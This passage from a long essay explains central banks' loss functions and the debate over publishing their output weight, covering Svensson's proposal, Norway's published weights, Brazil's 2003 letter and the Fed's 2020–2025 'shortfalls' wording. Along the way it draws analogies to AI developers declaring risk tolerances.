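Central banks must balance low inflation against employment several times a year. Raising interest rates lowers inflation, but firms invest less and some people lose their jobs. If a central bank raises rates too far, it causes needless unemployment, and if it doesn't raise them far enough, prices keep climbing. Economists describe this trade-off with a standard formula called a loss function, and since the early 2000s they have argued about whether central banks should publish the weights they use in it. Norway's central bank published its weights, so its experience is one of the few practical tests of declaring a preference in numbers.

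### A formula for two goals

Many central banks aim for a fixed rate of inflation, often 2% a year. The *inflation gap* is actual inflation minus that target. The *output gap* is the percentage by which the economy's output differs from the highest level it can sustain without pushing up inflation. When the output gap is negative, factories stand idle and people are out of work. A *loss function* is a formula for how bad each outcome is, and the usual one for central banks combines the two gaps:

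loss = (inflation gap)² + λ × (output gap)².

The Greek letter λ (lambda) stands for the weight on output relative to inflation. If λ is 0.5, an output gap of one percentage point is half as bad as an inflation gap of one point. A bank with a λ of zero would care only about inflation.

Squaring the gaps makes a two-point gap four times as bad as a one-point gap, so a bank that follows the formula tolerates small misses and works hard to avoid large ones. Squaring also makes a gap above the target as bad as an equal gap below it. λ therefore reflects how the bank weighs its two goals against each other, not whether it would rather err high or low.

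Interest rates take a year or more to have their full effect, so the bank applies the formula to forecasts. In an invented example, a jump in oil prices is about to push inflation two points above the target, and each point the bank takes off inflation costs a point of output. The bank considers three plans:

| Plan | Inflation gap | Output gap | Loss if λ = 0.2 | Loss if λ = 0.5 | Loss if λ = 4 |
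|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave rates alone | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | **4** |
| Raise them somewhat | 1 | −1 | 1.2 | **1.5** | 5 |
| Raise them a lot | 0 | −2 | **0.8** | 2 | 16 |

The forecasts are the same whatever λ is, but the best plan changes. The middle plan is best at any λ between 1/3 and 3, so a rough range for λ would be enough to choose among these three plans.

A bank that can set rates anywhere in between needs a more exact figure. In this example, its best plan leaves an inflation gap equal to λ times the shortfall in output. If λ is 0.5, inflation is 0.67 percentage points above the target and output is 1.33% below its sustainable level. If λ is 0.75, the gaps are 0.86 points and 1.14%. The bank with the higher λ lets inflation stay up for longer to keep more people in work.

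λ is not a loss ratio, because it compares two goals and not two mistakes about the same yes-or-no question. But like a declared loss ratio, it would help outsiders tell a disagreement about values from one about forecasts.

### Svensson's case for announcing the weight

By the early 2000s, several central banks were publishing their inflation targets and forecasts. They acknowledged that they also cared about output but didn't say how much. In *The Inflation Forecast and the Loss Function*, Lars Svensson (2003) argued that they should announce the whole loss function, including a number for λ, the weight on stabilizing output relative to inflation. Svensson had done much to develop the theory of inflation targeting and later became a deputy governor of Sweden's central bank.

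His main reason was that people misunderstood what the banks were trying to do. Laurence Meyer, then a governor of the US Federal Reserve, had described the central banks of New Zealand, Canada and the United Kingdom as ranking price stability above all else, unlike those of the United States and Australia. Svensson thought Meyer was wrong, because all of these banks gave some weight to output. The public was even more likely than a central banker to make this kind of mistake.

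In *Is Inflation Targeting Best-Practice Monetary Policy?*, Faust and Henderson (2003), both economists at the Federal Reserve, made a related complaint. A central bank has to get average inflation right and decide how far inflation may stray from that average for the sake of other goals. An inflation target takes care of the average. Faust and Henderson thought that banks' emphasis on the target sometimes obscured how the banks decided how much straying to allow.

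Svensson also proposed that each member of the committee that sets interest rates choose a λ, and that the committee adopt the median. If five members chose 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1 and 2, the committee's λ would be 0.5, even if the last member chose 20 instead of 2. Members who couldn't name a figure could rank a few possible outcomes instead. In the invented example, a member who prefers the middle plan to both of the others has a λ between a third and 3, and further choices would narrow the range.

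From then on, all members would apply the common λ, though any who disagreed could publish their own. The staff would prepare several plans for interest rates, with forecasts for each, and the committee would choose the plan with the lowest loss. Members could still use their judgement in making the forecasts.

A bank would have to publish its formula along with λ, because two people could announce the same λ and still want different policies. Charles Goodhart, a former member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, had written that his own losses rose in proportion to each gap, not its square. Svensson found this counterintuitive, because it makes closing the last tenth of a point as urgent as taking a tenth off a gap of two points. With λ at 0.5 and no squaring, the three plans in the example have losses of 2, 1.5 and 1, so the bank should raise rates a lot instead of somewhat.

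### Objections from people who had sat in the room

Goodhart had raised several objections in 2001, which Svensson quoted and answered. Frederic Mishkin sided with Goodhart in *Can Central Bank Transparency Go Too Far?* (2004) and added more objections. Mishkin had attended meetings of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee in the 1990s as research director at the New York Fed.

He doubted that the members could state a λ at all. In his experience, they didn't think in terms of loss functions, and he suspected that even brilliant economists would struggle to name their own λ. He accepted that real decisions reveal a λ, but thought that people, including himself, would find hypothetical decisions too hard. This is a good argument against demanding an exact figure, but a weaker one against asking for a range, since a member who can choose between two plans in a real meeting can probably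 say that a λ of 0.01 or 100 would be absurd.

Goodhart and Mishkin also doubted that a committee could agree. Members come and go, and they may change their minds as circumstances change, so the committee would have to keep reopening the question. Cukierman (2007), in *The Limits of Transparency*, thought settling on a permanent λ would probably be more controversial than settling on an interest rate at each meeting. In the invented example, a member with a λ of 0.4 and another with a λ of 2.5 would both vote for the middle plan. If they first had to agree on a single λ, they might argue at length about a difference that did not affect the decision.

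Svensson's median would prevent a deadlock, but it could be unstable. If the member who chose 0.3 retired and the successor chose 1.5, the committee's λ would double from 0.5 to 1. That might embarrass the bank, but the public might reasonably want to know that a new appointment had this effect.

Another objection was that the committee setting monetary policy might not have the right to choose λ. The Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, sets the Bank of England's inflation target, and Goodhart worried that a committee that set its own λ would seem to be choosing its own goals, creating a "democratic deficit". Svensson replied that the Chancellor had already told the committee to avoid undesirable swings in output, without specifying how much weight to give them. The committee therefore had to interpret the instruction anyway, and if it published its interpretation, the Chancellor could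 object. Mishkin still thought that officials who chose λ would be setting goals that belong to politics, but he expected politicians to find the choice even harder.

Svensson's argument is stronger. A committee that keeps its λ private has still made a choice, as has an AI developer that states no risk tolerance, and elected politicians have less control over a choice they cannot see. Developers have no equivalent of the Chancellor's letter. They may have no right to decide how much danger the public should bear, but keeping their decision private doesn't give them that right.

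Willem Buiter, another former member of the Bank of England's committee, raised a more basic difficulty in a letter to Cukierman. He argued that the bank's legal mandate put price stability strictly first, so no λ could represent it. A bank with such a mandate would consider output only when choosing between plans that were equally good for inflation. An AI developer might likewise insist that safety comes first and can't be traded for other benefits. Under the break-even rule, its loss ratio would be infinite, and it would have to restrict every model with any chance of being dangerous. A developer that has released such a model has not put safety strictly first, just as a central bank that brings inflation down slowly to protect jobs has not put price stability strictly first.

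### What the public might do with the number

Mishkin's last objection was that announcing a loss function could do damage. He judged all such proposals by the principle "Keep It Simple Stupid". An inflation target is easy to explain, but he thought a formula with two goals would confuse people and might lead them to expect the bank to prevent every slowdown. Workers and firms might then raise wages and prices more freely, believing the bank would not let output fall to stop them. If the bank allowed these increases, inflation would end up higher and output would be no steadier.

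This objection is stronger than the ones about committees, which describe inconveniences. It explains how a truthful declaration could make the outcome worse, because people change their behaviour when they learn what the bank will tolerate. But the effect depends on what they believed before. If they already assume that the bank cares about output, announcing a low λ might make them expect less help.

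A bank that announced λ would also have to publish its estimate of the output gap, which depends on the economy's sustainable output, and nobody can observe that directly. Mishkin pointed out that American policymakers did not recognise until the 1980s that growth in sustainable output had slowed after 1973. He cited research by Athanasios Orphanides, who blamed the inflation of the 1970s partly on the Federal Reserve trying too hard to close output gaps it had misjudged.

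Suppose that in the invented economy, inflation is one point above target and a bank with a λ of 0.5 believes output is 2% below its sustainable level. By its formula, the bank should leave rates alone. But if output is actually at that level, it should raise rates enough to lower inflation by two-thirds of a point. The bank would have followed its declared preference and still made the wrong decision, because it misjudged output. An AI developer that underestimated a model's danger could make the same kind of mistake even with a faultless loss ratio.

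Cukierman suspected that some banks also kept silent because they feared a recession more than a boom of the same size, and admitting this could lead people to expect higher inflation. After reviewing the arguments for secrecy, he knew of no efficiency argument for hiding the relative weight on output. He concluded that banks should disclose it for the sake of democratic accountability, although he expected most committee members to resist.

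### The "dirty little secret" and a letter from Brazil

Mishkin also criticized the banks' silence, calling their reluctance to admit that they cared about output the "dirty little secret of central banking". In 1994 Alan Blinder, then vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, said at a conference that there was a short-run trade-off between inflation and output and that monetary policy should take both into account. Mishkin thought economists' models implied this and central bankers privately believed it. Other central bankers and the press attacked Blinder for saying so, and a *Newsweek* columnist declared him unfit for the job.

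Mishkin thought the silence was dishonest and could backfire. People who noticed the gap between what a bank did and what it admitted might stop trusting its other statements, while others might conclude that the bank didn't care about jobs and stop supporting its independence.

He wanted banks to explain their trade-offs through particular decisions, as Brazil's central bank had done. After a collapse in the currency in 2002, inflation in Brazil rose far above the target. In January 2003 the bank wrote an open letter to the finance minister explaining why it would not try to return to its original target of 4% that year. It added 1.7 points for a shock to regulated prices and 2.8 points for part of the inflation already under way, giving a new target of 8.5%. It also described the faster routes it had rejected:

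| Inflation aim for 2003 | Expected fall in output |
|---|---|
| 8.5% (chosen) | Not among the figures Mishkin gives |
| 6.5% | 1.6% |
| 4% | 7.3% |

Readers could get a rough idea of λ from these figures. Treat the falls in output as output gaps, and assume that the chosen plan involved none. Measured against the original 4% target, the chosen plan had an inflation gap of 4.5 points and the 6.5% plan a gap of 2.5 points. Preferring the chosen plan then implies that

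4.5² < 2.5² + λ × 1.6²,

so λ was at least about 5.5. If the bank had already written off the 1.7 points from regulated prices, the gaps were 2.8 and 0.8 points and the minimum falls to about 2.8. The calculation covers only one year and leaves out the cost of getting inflation down later, so neither figure is a reliable estimate. But both suggest that Brazil's central bank gave output a great deal of weight in that crisis.

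The letter was informative because it included the options the bank had rejected. OpenAI didn't include rejected options when it published the error rates of its biology filters. A developer that isn't ready to declare a ratio could still publish the stricter and looser safeguards it considered, with the errors it expected from each.

### What the simulations found

Faust and Svensson (1998), in *Transparency and Credibility*, studied whether openness about a central bank's aims improves policy. In their model, people cannot see the bank's aims and have to infer them from what happens. The level of output the bank wants shifts over time, for example because its committee changes or politicians put pressure on it. The bank can raise output briefly by letting inflation rise more than people expect. Afterwards, people see the inflation but do not know how much of it the bank intended.

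In this model, transparency is the share of the accidental part that the bank later reveals. When the bank reveals more, people can work out more accurately what it was trying to do, and its reputation suffers more if it keeps surprising them, which gives it a reason to restrain itself.

Cukierman reports that Faust and Svensson tried 100,000 combinations of numerical assumptions and found full transparency best for society in about 80% of them. That share depends on which combinations they tried and on how the model works, so it is not the probability that transparency would help a real central bank. According to Cukierman, Henrik Jensen changed one important assumption in 2002, letting firms set prices partly by the inflation they expect. News about the bank's shifting aims then makes expectations swing, which moves prices at once. The bank has to use its interest rate to calm inflation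 and can do less to steady output, so partial transparency may be best.

The 80% also bears only indirectly on Svensson's proposal. The hidden quantity in the model is the level of output that the bank wants, not λ, and people learn about it from the bank's account of its accidents. Faust and Svensson found that the result was worst of all if people could observe the bank's goals directly. The bank could no longer improve its reputation by acting with restraint, because people learned nothing new from its actions.

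That result counts against using declarations to replace evidence about conduct. But the model depends on the temptation to surprise people with inflation, which AI developers do not have, so neither the 80% nor the worst case applies to them. In the model, full transparency was often good for society but not for the bank, and this finding may apply more generally. If it holds for developers, few will volunteer to be fully transparent.

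### Norway publishes its weights

When Mishkin and Cukierman wrote, neither knew of a central bank that had revealed its loss function. Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, was already moving in that direction. In 2005 it began publishing forecasts of its own interest rate, along with criteria for judging whether a planned path for the rate was appropriate. In 2010 it first wrote those criteria as a loss function. Evjen and Kloster (2012), in *Norges Bank’s new monetary policy loss function*, explain the version that the bank published in March 2012. It adds up four squared terms:

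| Squared term | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation minus the target, then 2.5% | 1 | Keep inflation close to the target |
| Output gap | 0.75 (previously 0.5) | Steady output, and restrain booms in borrowing |
| Change in the interest rate since the last period | 0.25 | Avoid abrupt moves |
| Interest rate minus its normal level | 0.05 | Discourage long spells of very low or very high rates |

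Although the last weight is small, an interest rate four points below normal adds 0.8 to the loss, slightly more than a one-point output gap does. Norges Bank introduced this term in 2012 because it feared that very low rates would encourage people to borrow too much, which could lead to a financial crisis. The new term replaced one that had kept the interest rate close to a simple rule.

The increase in λ from 0.5 to 0.75 had the same purpose. Evjen and Kloster, who worked at the bank, explain that debt and house prices often build up when the economy is running hot, so a higher weight on the output gap may lower the risk of a crisis. A reader who knew only the two values would have wrongly assumed that the bank raised λ because it had come to care 50% more about output.

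Norway's formula also differed from Svensson's proposal by including interest rates. Svensson saw no good reason for a bank with an inflation target to include them in its loss function, and preferred to treat financial stability as a constraint that applies only in exceptional circumstances. Norges Bank stated that the interest rate had not become a goal in itself. It had added the term, one of the four with published weights, partly to make up for analytical tools that did not capture the effects of low rates well.

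The new weights mattered most when the two goals conflicted. If strong demand pushes up both inflation and output, higher interest rates reduce both gaps, and the bank hardly needs to know λ. If a rise in costs pushes inflation up and output down, the bank has to choose between stabilizing one and stabilizing the other. Evjen and Kloster report that under the new formula the bank would change interest rates less after a cost shock, but would respond to a change in demand much as before.

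They also make clear that the new formula did not change policy. Norges Bank had been taking the risk of a financial crisis into account for years, and it adjusted the formula to fit how it had behaved since the crisis that began in 2007. This limits how far critics could use the published λ to hold the bank to account. If a bank revises its declared preference whenever it acts differently, critics can never show that it broke its word. The bank could still use the formula to check whether it was treating similar situations alike, and it had to publicly explain any change to a weight.

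### A formula fitted to past decisions

Ten years later, Norges Bank (2022) was more explicit about the loss function's limits, cautioning in its *Monetary Policy Handbook* that the weights do not necessarily reflect how important its decision-makers think each goal is. Its staff use the loss function with a model of the Norwegian economy, and they aim above all to reproduce how the bank has responded in the past. When they change the model, they often have to change the loss function too, so that the two still fit the bank's record.

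The invented economy shows how large this effect could be. With λ at 0.75, and if cutting inflation by one point lowers output by one point, the bank accepts 0.75 points of extra inflation for each 1% of lost output. If its economists revise the model and now think that the same cut lowers output by two points, the bank would have to halve λ to 0.375 to keep the same balance. Outsiders who looked only at λ would think that the bank cared less about jobs, even though its values had not changed.

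A declared loss ratio for AI models would have the same weakness. Suppose a developer knows that its tests exaggerate the odds of danger tenfold. It could declare a ratio a tenth as high as its real one and make the same decisions. The declared ratio would accurately describe how the developer uses its tests, but not how bad it thinks a missed danger would be. Outsiders couldn't interpret the ratio without knowing how the developer arrives at its probabilities.

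Norges Bank's formula also differs from its stated view of unemployment. The bank sees appreciable costs when employment falls below the highest level compatible with stable prices. It sees no costs in employment above that level, except through higher wages and prices. Yet in the formula, which sets λ at 0.75, output 1% too high adds as much to the loss as output 1% too low. The formula would therefore count a boom as a loss even if inflation were exactly on target, when the bank's stated view implies no cost.

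The bank keeps the symmetric formula partly because it makes the model easier to solve. To reflect its real preference, the bank can use a more complicated formula or adjust the resulting interest rate path by judgement. It always assesses the path against other information anyway. It also points out that lopsided goals can push average inflation away from the target.

Anyone who took the formula literally would therefore get the bank's error preference wrong. The formula implies a loss ratio of 1 to 1 between employment that is too low and employment that is too high, but the text around it implies that the bank considers a shortfall much worse. The text is more accurate than the formula, although it doesn't specify a ratio.

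### Inferring the weight from forecasts

In 2026 Norway's finance ministry was reviewing Norges Bank's mandate and asked for the bank's assessment. The bank's *Input to the evaluation of the Regulation on Monetary Policy* (2026) treats λ, the weight on output relative to inflation, as a value that nobody can observe directly and that may change with circumstances. A central bank may want to give inflation more weight if people begin to doubt that it will come back down, and output more weight in a deep slump that could do lasting damage to the economy. A single published λ would be wrong in at least one of these situations.

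The best λ for a bank may differ from the public's. Norges Bank reviews research suggesting that recessions do more harm than older models implied, and that the right λ for society may be above 1. But it also cites the economist Kenneth Rogoff, who showed in 1985 that a society may do better to appoint a central banker who cares more about inflation than the public does. People then expect lower inflation, which makes inflation easier to control. A bank could therefore declare a λ much lower than the public's and still serve the public well.

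The bank then tried to infer λ from forecasts. It compared itself with the central banks of Sweden and New Zealand from the end of 2021, when inflation rose by about as much in all three countries. Each bank publishes forecasts of inflation and output that assume its own planned interest rates. A bank that disliked the balance between the two gaps in its forecast could have planned different rates, so the balance indicates its λ. In the invented economy, an observer who saw a forecast of inflation 0.86 points too high and output 1.14% too low could divide the first figure by the second to get a λ of 0.75.

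For each report up to the end of 2025, Norges Bank averaged the forecast gaps from one to three years ahead. Its forecasts generally showed output falling less, and inflation staying above target for longer, than those of the other two banks. This suggests that Norges Bank had the highest λ of the three.

The comparison could mislead if interest rates work differently in the three countries, just as the revised model in the example changed the meaning of λ. Rates take effect sooner in the Swedish and New Zealand banks' models than in Norges Bank's, so leaving out the first year might have distorted the result. Norges Bank therefore repeated the exercise with all three years, giving more weight to the quarters in which interest rates have the most effect in each bank's own model, and the ranking stayed the same.

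Some of the forecasts do not fit the theory. When inflation first rose sharply, all three banks forecast that both inflation and output would be too high. Higher interest rates would have reduced both gaps, so no value of λ explains why the banks did not plan them. Norges Bank suggests that they may have been unsure what large increases would do, worried about financial markets or reluctant to change their published plans suddenly. An outsider who inferred λ from those months alone would have mistaken this hesitation for a preference.

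Even this rough ranking required far more information than AI developers provide. The three banks published their planned interest rates and the results they expected several times a year for four years. Even so, Norges Bank gave only a ranking, not a figure for its own λ, although it had published a figure of 0.75 fourteen years earlier.

Until the end of 2023, New Zealand's central bank had a legal duty to give employment equal standing with price stability, whereas Norges Bank's mandate made low and stable inflation the overriding goal. Yet even in those years, Norges Bank appears to have given more weight to output than New Zealand's bank did. This suggests that a committee's judgement may matter more than the wording of its mandate, though the comparison covers too few banks to support strong conclusions.

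## The Federal Reserve's declared asymmetry, 2020 to 2025

Norges Bank's formula treated too much employment as equally bad as too little, although the bank thought a shortfall was much worse. In August 2020 the US Federal Reserve added a similar preference to its official strategy statement, using a single word and no number to show how strong the preference was. Inflation passed the Fed's target seven months later, and the Fed removed the word after five years.

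Congress requires the Fed to pursue stable prices and *maximum employment*. The Fed's rate-setting committee takes stable prices to mean 2% inflation a year. Maximum employment is the most employment the economy can sustain without pushing inflation up. From 2012, the committee aimed to reduce "deviations" of employment from that maximum in either direction. In 2020, it replaced "deviations" with "shortfalls". Fortune (2020) reported that the change played down the old concern that low unemployment can cause excess inflation.

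Nobody can observe maximum employment, so the committee has to estimate it. When unemployment falls below the level the committee thinks the economy can sustain, it can make two kinds of error. If it raises interest rates when inflation was not coming, that is a false alarm, and some people lose their jobs unnecessarily. If it waits while inflation is building, that is a miss. Under the old wording, an estimate that employment was too high was a reason to raise rates, but under the new wording that estimate was no longer enough. The Fed had declared that it would rather risk a miss than a false alarm, the opposite of what Anthropic and OpenAI declared about dangerous models.

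The Fed did not declare how much more it minded employment shortfalls than overshoots. Eggertsson and Kohn (2023), in *The Inflation Surge of the 2020s*, compare the old and new statements line by line and express the change as a loss function with two weights, one for employment below the maximum and one for employment above it. On a literal reading, the second weight is zero, but any weight smaller than the first would also fit, so readers could not tell whether the Fed minded an overshoot slightly less than a shortfall or not at all. In the speech that introduced the change, Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, made an exception: employment above its estimated maximum would cause concern if there were signs of unwanted inflation or other risks. The committee did not include that exception in its one-page statement.

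### Why it seemed right

In December 2015, with unemployment at 5%, the committee began raising interest rates. It thought the economy could sustain unemployment of about 4.9%, and expected inflation to rise to its 2% target as unemployment fell further. By July 2019 unemployment was 3.7% and inflation was still below target. Eggertsson and Kohn describe a growing consensus among policymakers that the increases had been a mistake.

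*The Origins, Structure, and Results of the Federal Reserve's 2019–20 Review* (Gourio, Johannsen and López-Salido, 2025) reports that inflation averaged about 1.35% a year from 2012 to 2019. This worried the Fed because a central bank can raise its interest rate as far as it likes but can hardly cut it below zero, a limit called the *lower bound*. Powell (2025) recalled in *Monetary Policy and the Fed's Framework Review* that the Fed's rate had been stuck there for seven years after the 2008 financial crisis. The Fed had cut its rate by at least 5 percentage points in each of the previous two downturns, and by the late 2010s it no longer had that much room. It could still raise rates if it waited too long and inflation rose, but it might have no good remedy if it raised them too early and the economy slumped.

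Letting unemployment fall too low also seemed likely to do little harm. One widely cited estimate was that a one-point fall in unemployment adds only 0.34 points to inflation. At fifteen public events around the country, the Fed heard how a long expansion had helped people who usually struggle to find work, and heard little about inflation.

Under the break-even rule, a Fed that considered a false alarm three times as bad as a miss would raise rates early only if it thought the chance of excess inflation was above 75%. That position was defensible given the evidence of 2019.

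### How a known asymmetry raises inflation

In a hypothetical economy, a shock is equally likely to raise or lower employment by 1%, and the central bank sets interest rates before it knows which will happen. Inflation rises by half a percentage point for each 1% that employment is above its maximum, and falls by the same amount for each 1% below. The bank minimises the squared gaps of inflation from its target and employment from its maximum, giving employment half the weight of inflation (λ = 0.5).

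The bank aims at maximum employment if it counts gaps in both directions. If it counts only shortfalls, it aims 0.5% higher, so that a bad shock leaves employment 0.5% short instead of 1%, but it accepts inflation that averages a quarter of a point above target.

That works only while workers and firms expect inflation to be on target. Once they know which error the bank fears, they expect higher inflation and raise wages and prices in advance. Extra jobs now cost the bank more inflation, so it stops aiming so high. In the end, employment is no higher on average than under the symmetric rule, but inflation is:

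| Gaps the bank counts | Inflation people expect | Average employment | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both directions | On target | At its maximum | On target |
| Shortfalls only | On target | 0.5% above maximum | 0.25 points above target |
| Shortfalls only | 0.5 points above target | At its maximum | 0.5 points above target |

In this example, holding the preference creates extra jobs but also some extra inflation. When the public learns of the preference, the extra jobs disappear and the extra inflation doubles.

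Alex Cukierman and Stefan Gerlach described this bias in 2003. In the older theory, central banks caused inflation by aiming for more output than the economy could sustain, but Cukierman explains that this bias arises even if a bank doesn't, on average, aim that high. The new theory predicts higher inflation in countries with more variable supply shocks, because a bank that fears shortfalls has more to guard against there. Cukierman and Gerlach found this pattern among the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In the same year, Francisco Ruge-Murcia found that the new theory fitted four decades of American inflation better than the old one. Neither finding is conclusive, since a country with larger shocks may differ in other ways too, but the Fed had reason to expect the effect long before 2020.

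Eggertsson and Kohn build a similar model but assume that people keep expecting inflation to be on target. If inflation barely responds to employment, the asymmetry can then create many jobs and almost no inflation. Much depends on that assumption. Suppose each extra 1% of employment in the invented economy added only a tenth of a point to inflation. Average inflation would be 0.1 points above target if nobody expected the bias, but 2.5 points above it if everybody did. Extra jobs would add so little inflation that only high inflation would stop the bank from pursuing them.

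An upward bias can be useful if something else is holding inflation down. Bianchi, Melosi and Rottner argued in *Hitting the Elusive Inflation Target* (2021) that the lower bound on interest rates does this. A central bank can always raise rates against high inflation but cannot always cut them against low inflation, so if it reacts equally strongly to both, inflation will average below its target. Reacting less strongly to high inflation corrects the average. Their asymmetry concerns inflation rather than employment, but Eggertsson and Kohn note that an asymmetry about employment could cancel the same downward bias.

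From 2012 to 2019, inflation averaged about 0.65 percentage points below target, so an upward push of half a point would have been welcome, but only while the lower bound on interest rates remained the main problem.

### What happened in 2021 and 2022

Three weeks after publishing the new statement, the committee said it expected to keep rates near zero until employment had reached its maximum and inflation had reached 2% and was on course to exceed it moderately for some time. Robert Kaplan of the Dallas Fed dissented because he wanted more flexibility. The committee included an escape clause for new risks but never used it.

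Inflation passed the Fed's 2% target in March 2021, reached 5% by October and peaked at 6.8% in June 2022. The Fed first raised rates in March 2022, a year after inflation passed the target.

Eggertsson and Kohn conclude that the asymmetry and the September guidance both contributed to the delay. They think an earlier response would probably have lowered inflation somewhat, but don't estimate by how much. They also acknowledge that their account deliberately gives the framework too much weight.

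Romer and Romer (2024), in *Did the Federal Reserve's 2020 Policy Framework Limit Its Response to Inflation?*, agree that the framework slowed the Fed, but they blame an overambitious idea of maximum employment and the committee's reluctance to act on forecasts, not the word "shortfalls". They read the committee's statements and minutes, the Fed's semiannual reports and its leaders' speeches through 2022. The asymmetry could delay a rate increase only if the committee thought employment was above its maximum, and Romer and Romer found no sign that it ever did. In December 2021 unemployment was 4.2% and workers were quitting at near-record rates, yet most participants thought the economy had not reached maximum employment. In May 2022 John Williams of the New York Fed called the labour market "sizzling hot" but said only that it had reached maximum employment.

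These findings may be compatible. A committee that fears employment shortfalls could set its estimate of maximum employment high, and so act on that fear without ever admitting to an overshoot. Eggertsson and Kohn suggest that an asymmetric goal might influence how policymakers interpret new data in this way. Romer and Romer's method could not detect that influence, because the committee would report a shortfall in its minutes whether or not it had judged the labour market impartially.

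*How Much Has the Fed's New Policy Framework Contributed to Inflation?* (Cardamone, Consolvo and colleagues, 2024) estimates the shocks that hit the United States from early 2020 to mid-2022, then uses a model of the economy to simulate them under four rules for setting interest rates. The standard rule reacts to current inflation and to growth in output. A second rule represents "shortfalls" by reacting to output only when it shrinks. The paper also tests rules based on average inflation over four quarters, because the 2020 statement included a plan to make up for low inflation by later allowing inflation moderately above 2%.

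The asymmetric rule without averaging produced consistently higher inflation than the alternatives. Cardamone and colleagues also calculated the loss to society in each quarter:

| Rule | Loss, second quarter of 2021 | Loss, second quarter of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.41 | 1.36 |
| Standard, asymmetric | 0.65 | 1.48 |
| Average inflation | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Average inflation, asymmetric | 0.51 | 1.00 |

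The asymmetry made outcomes worse with or without averaging. But the last rule, which the paper treats as the Fed's actual policy, did worse than the standard rule in 2021 and better in 2022. These results are therefore stronger evidence against the asymmetry than against the framework as a whole.

The model's asymmetry also differs from the Fed's. The simulated bank ignored output in 2021 because output was growing. The real committee thought employment was still too low, so by its own account the asymmetry did not yet apply. The simulation is therefore better evidence of what such a rule might do if a bank followed it than of what the Fed's wording did in 2021.

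### The case for the wording

Employ America (2025), a think tank that campaigns for full employment, mostly blames forecasts. In September 2021 the committee forecast 2.3% inflation for 2022, excluding food and energy, and private forecasters surveyed in November gave the same figure. A central bank that feared both errors equally might also have waited to raise rates if it believed that forecast. Powell said twice that autumn that the Fed could raise rates before reaching maximum employment if inflation required it.

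Employ America also disputes that the employment goal was too ambitious. The committee's median estimate of long-run unemployment fell only slightly, from 4.1% at the end of 2019 to 4.0% in 2021. The share of people of prime working age with jobs was still two percentage points below its 2019 average in September 2021, and it later rose above that average. This is good evidence that the labour market had room to recover, though not that the Fed was right to keep rates near zero until it recovered.

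The forecasts explain the Fed's waiting in the summer of 2021 better than its waiting in December. By December the committee expected inflation to stay above target for several years and unemployment to fall to 3.5%. It considered inflation more likely to exceed its forecast than to fall short of it, but still waited. The framework therefore probably delayed the Fed somewhat. Employ America doubts that acting two or three meetings earlier would have changed much, because the shock was global and the Fed later made up for the delay by raising rates faster. None of these studies reliably estimates how much the word "shortfalls" added to inflation.

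Romer and Romer recommended dropping the word "shortfalls" anyway. They identified six periods between 1967 and 2018 when Fed staff forecast unemployment well below its sustainable rate. Inflation rose in four of them, and a fifth coincided with the dot-com boom and bust. Employ America replies that these are coincidences without a consistent cause. It also points out that the Fed has a record of overestimating the sustainable rate. If so, "shortfalls" may have corrected a biased estimate as well as expressed a preference.

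### Holding the preference and announcing it

The Fed could have adopted the same preference without announcing it. According to Gourio and colleagues, staff had for several years before the review been giving the committee simulations that penalised unemployment only when it was too high. The committee therefore knew of the idea, but in those years it still raised rates early, so it apparently had not adopted it. We cannot observe what the Fed would have done in 2021 had it adopted the preference secretly.

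There is little evidence that the announcement did harm in the way the theory predicts, by raising the inflation people expect. Eggertsson and Kohn report that long-term expectations rose in 2021, but this reversed an earlier decline that had worried the Fed. Powell later credited stable expectations with helping inflation fall without a sharp rise in unemployment. If people had concluded that the Fed would always favour jobs over prices, expectations should have been harder to keep stable.

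Investors may have taken the announcement more seriously. Romer and Romer describe research by Bocola and others, who used daily market data and found a shift in how expectations of interest rates moved with expectations of inflation. Investors may have come to expect the Fed to react less to inflation, or they may have thought the inflation of 2021 would soon pass. The method also can't separate the effect of "shortfalls" from the effects of the framework's other parts.

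The announcement probably had its largest effect on the Fed itself. A committee can drop a private preference at its next meeting without embarrassment. Romer and Romer argue that explicit guidance makes a bank slower to change course, and that in 2021 the committee seems to have felt bound by its own. But that guidance was the detailed promise of September 2020, which according to Eggertsson and Kohn went further than the August statement required. The preference declared in August left the committee free to raise rates once inflation appeared, but the September promise to wait for maximum employment gave it much less freedom to do so, even with an escape clause.

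### The revision of August 2025

On 22 August 2025 the committee published a new statement, the Federal Reserve's *2025 Statement on Longer-Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy* (2025). It made four relevant changes:

| Subject | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Reduce "shortfalls" | Assess the maximum level, with no mention of "shortfalls" |
| Lower bound | Likely to constrain policy more often | A possible constraint, but no longer the focus |
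| Low inflation | Make up for it with inflation moderately above 2% | No plan to make up for it |
| Conflict between the goals | No mention of a "balanced approach" | A "balanced approach", as before 2020 |

Instead of bringing back "deviations", the committee wrote that "employment may at times run above real-time assessments" of its maximum without necessarily endangering price stability. Powell said of the thinking behind "shortfalls" that "we still have that view". But the new sentence makes a weaker claim. Even a bank that feared both errors equally could agree that an apparent overshoot may be harmless, so readers can't infer from the sentence which error the Fed would rather make.

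Powell said the committee removed "shortfalls" because people had not always understood the word as intended. The committee had not meant to rule out early rate increases permanently or to ignore a tight labour market. He added that the 2020 statement's emphasis on an "overly specific set of economic conditions" may have caused confusion. This explanation is somewhat generous to the Fed. The exception for signs of inflation had been public since Powell's speech in 2020, and the committee waited a year to raise rates even though it knew what it had meant.

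His point about specific conditions is more persuasive. The committee had declared its preference with a recovery like the one after the 2008 crisis in mind, when employment recovered before inflation reached its target. After the pandemic, inflation reached its target first, and the committee reaffirmed the statement under those conditions each January from 2021 to 2024.

A declared error preference should therefore include the conditions it depends on. Romer and Romer proposed this for the Fed's plan to make up for low inflation. They would have added a clause limiting the plan to periods when the lower bound had constrained the Fed. An AI developer might likewise declare a loss ratio of 10 to 1 because it can withdraw a dangerous model within hours. It would need to state that reason with the ratio, because the same ratio could be far too low for a model whose weights anyone can download.

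## Drug approval: a published error rate and the results that gather near it

The Federal Reserve announced which error it would rather make, but not how strong that preference was. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works with a publicly known limit on how often one error may happen, but people can't tell from that limit how bad the agency thinks either error is.

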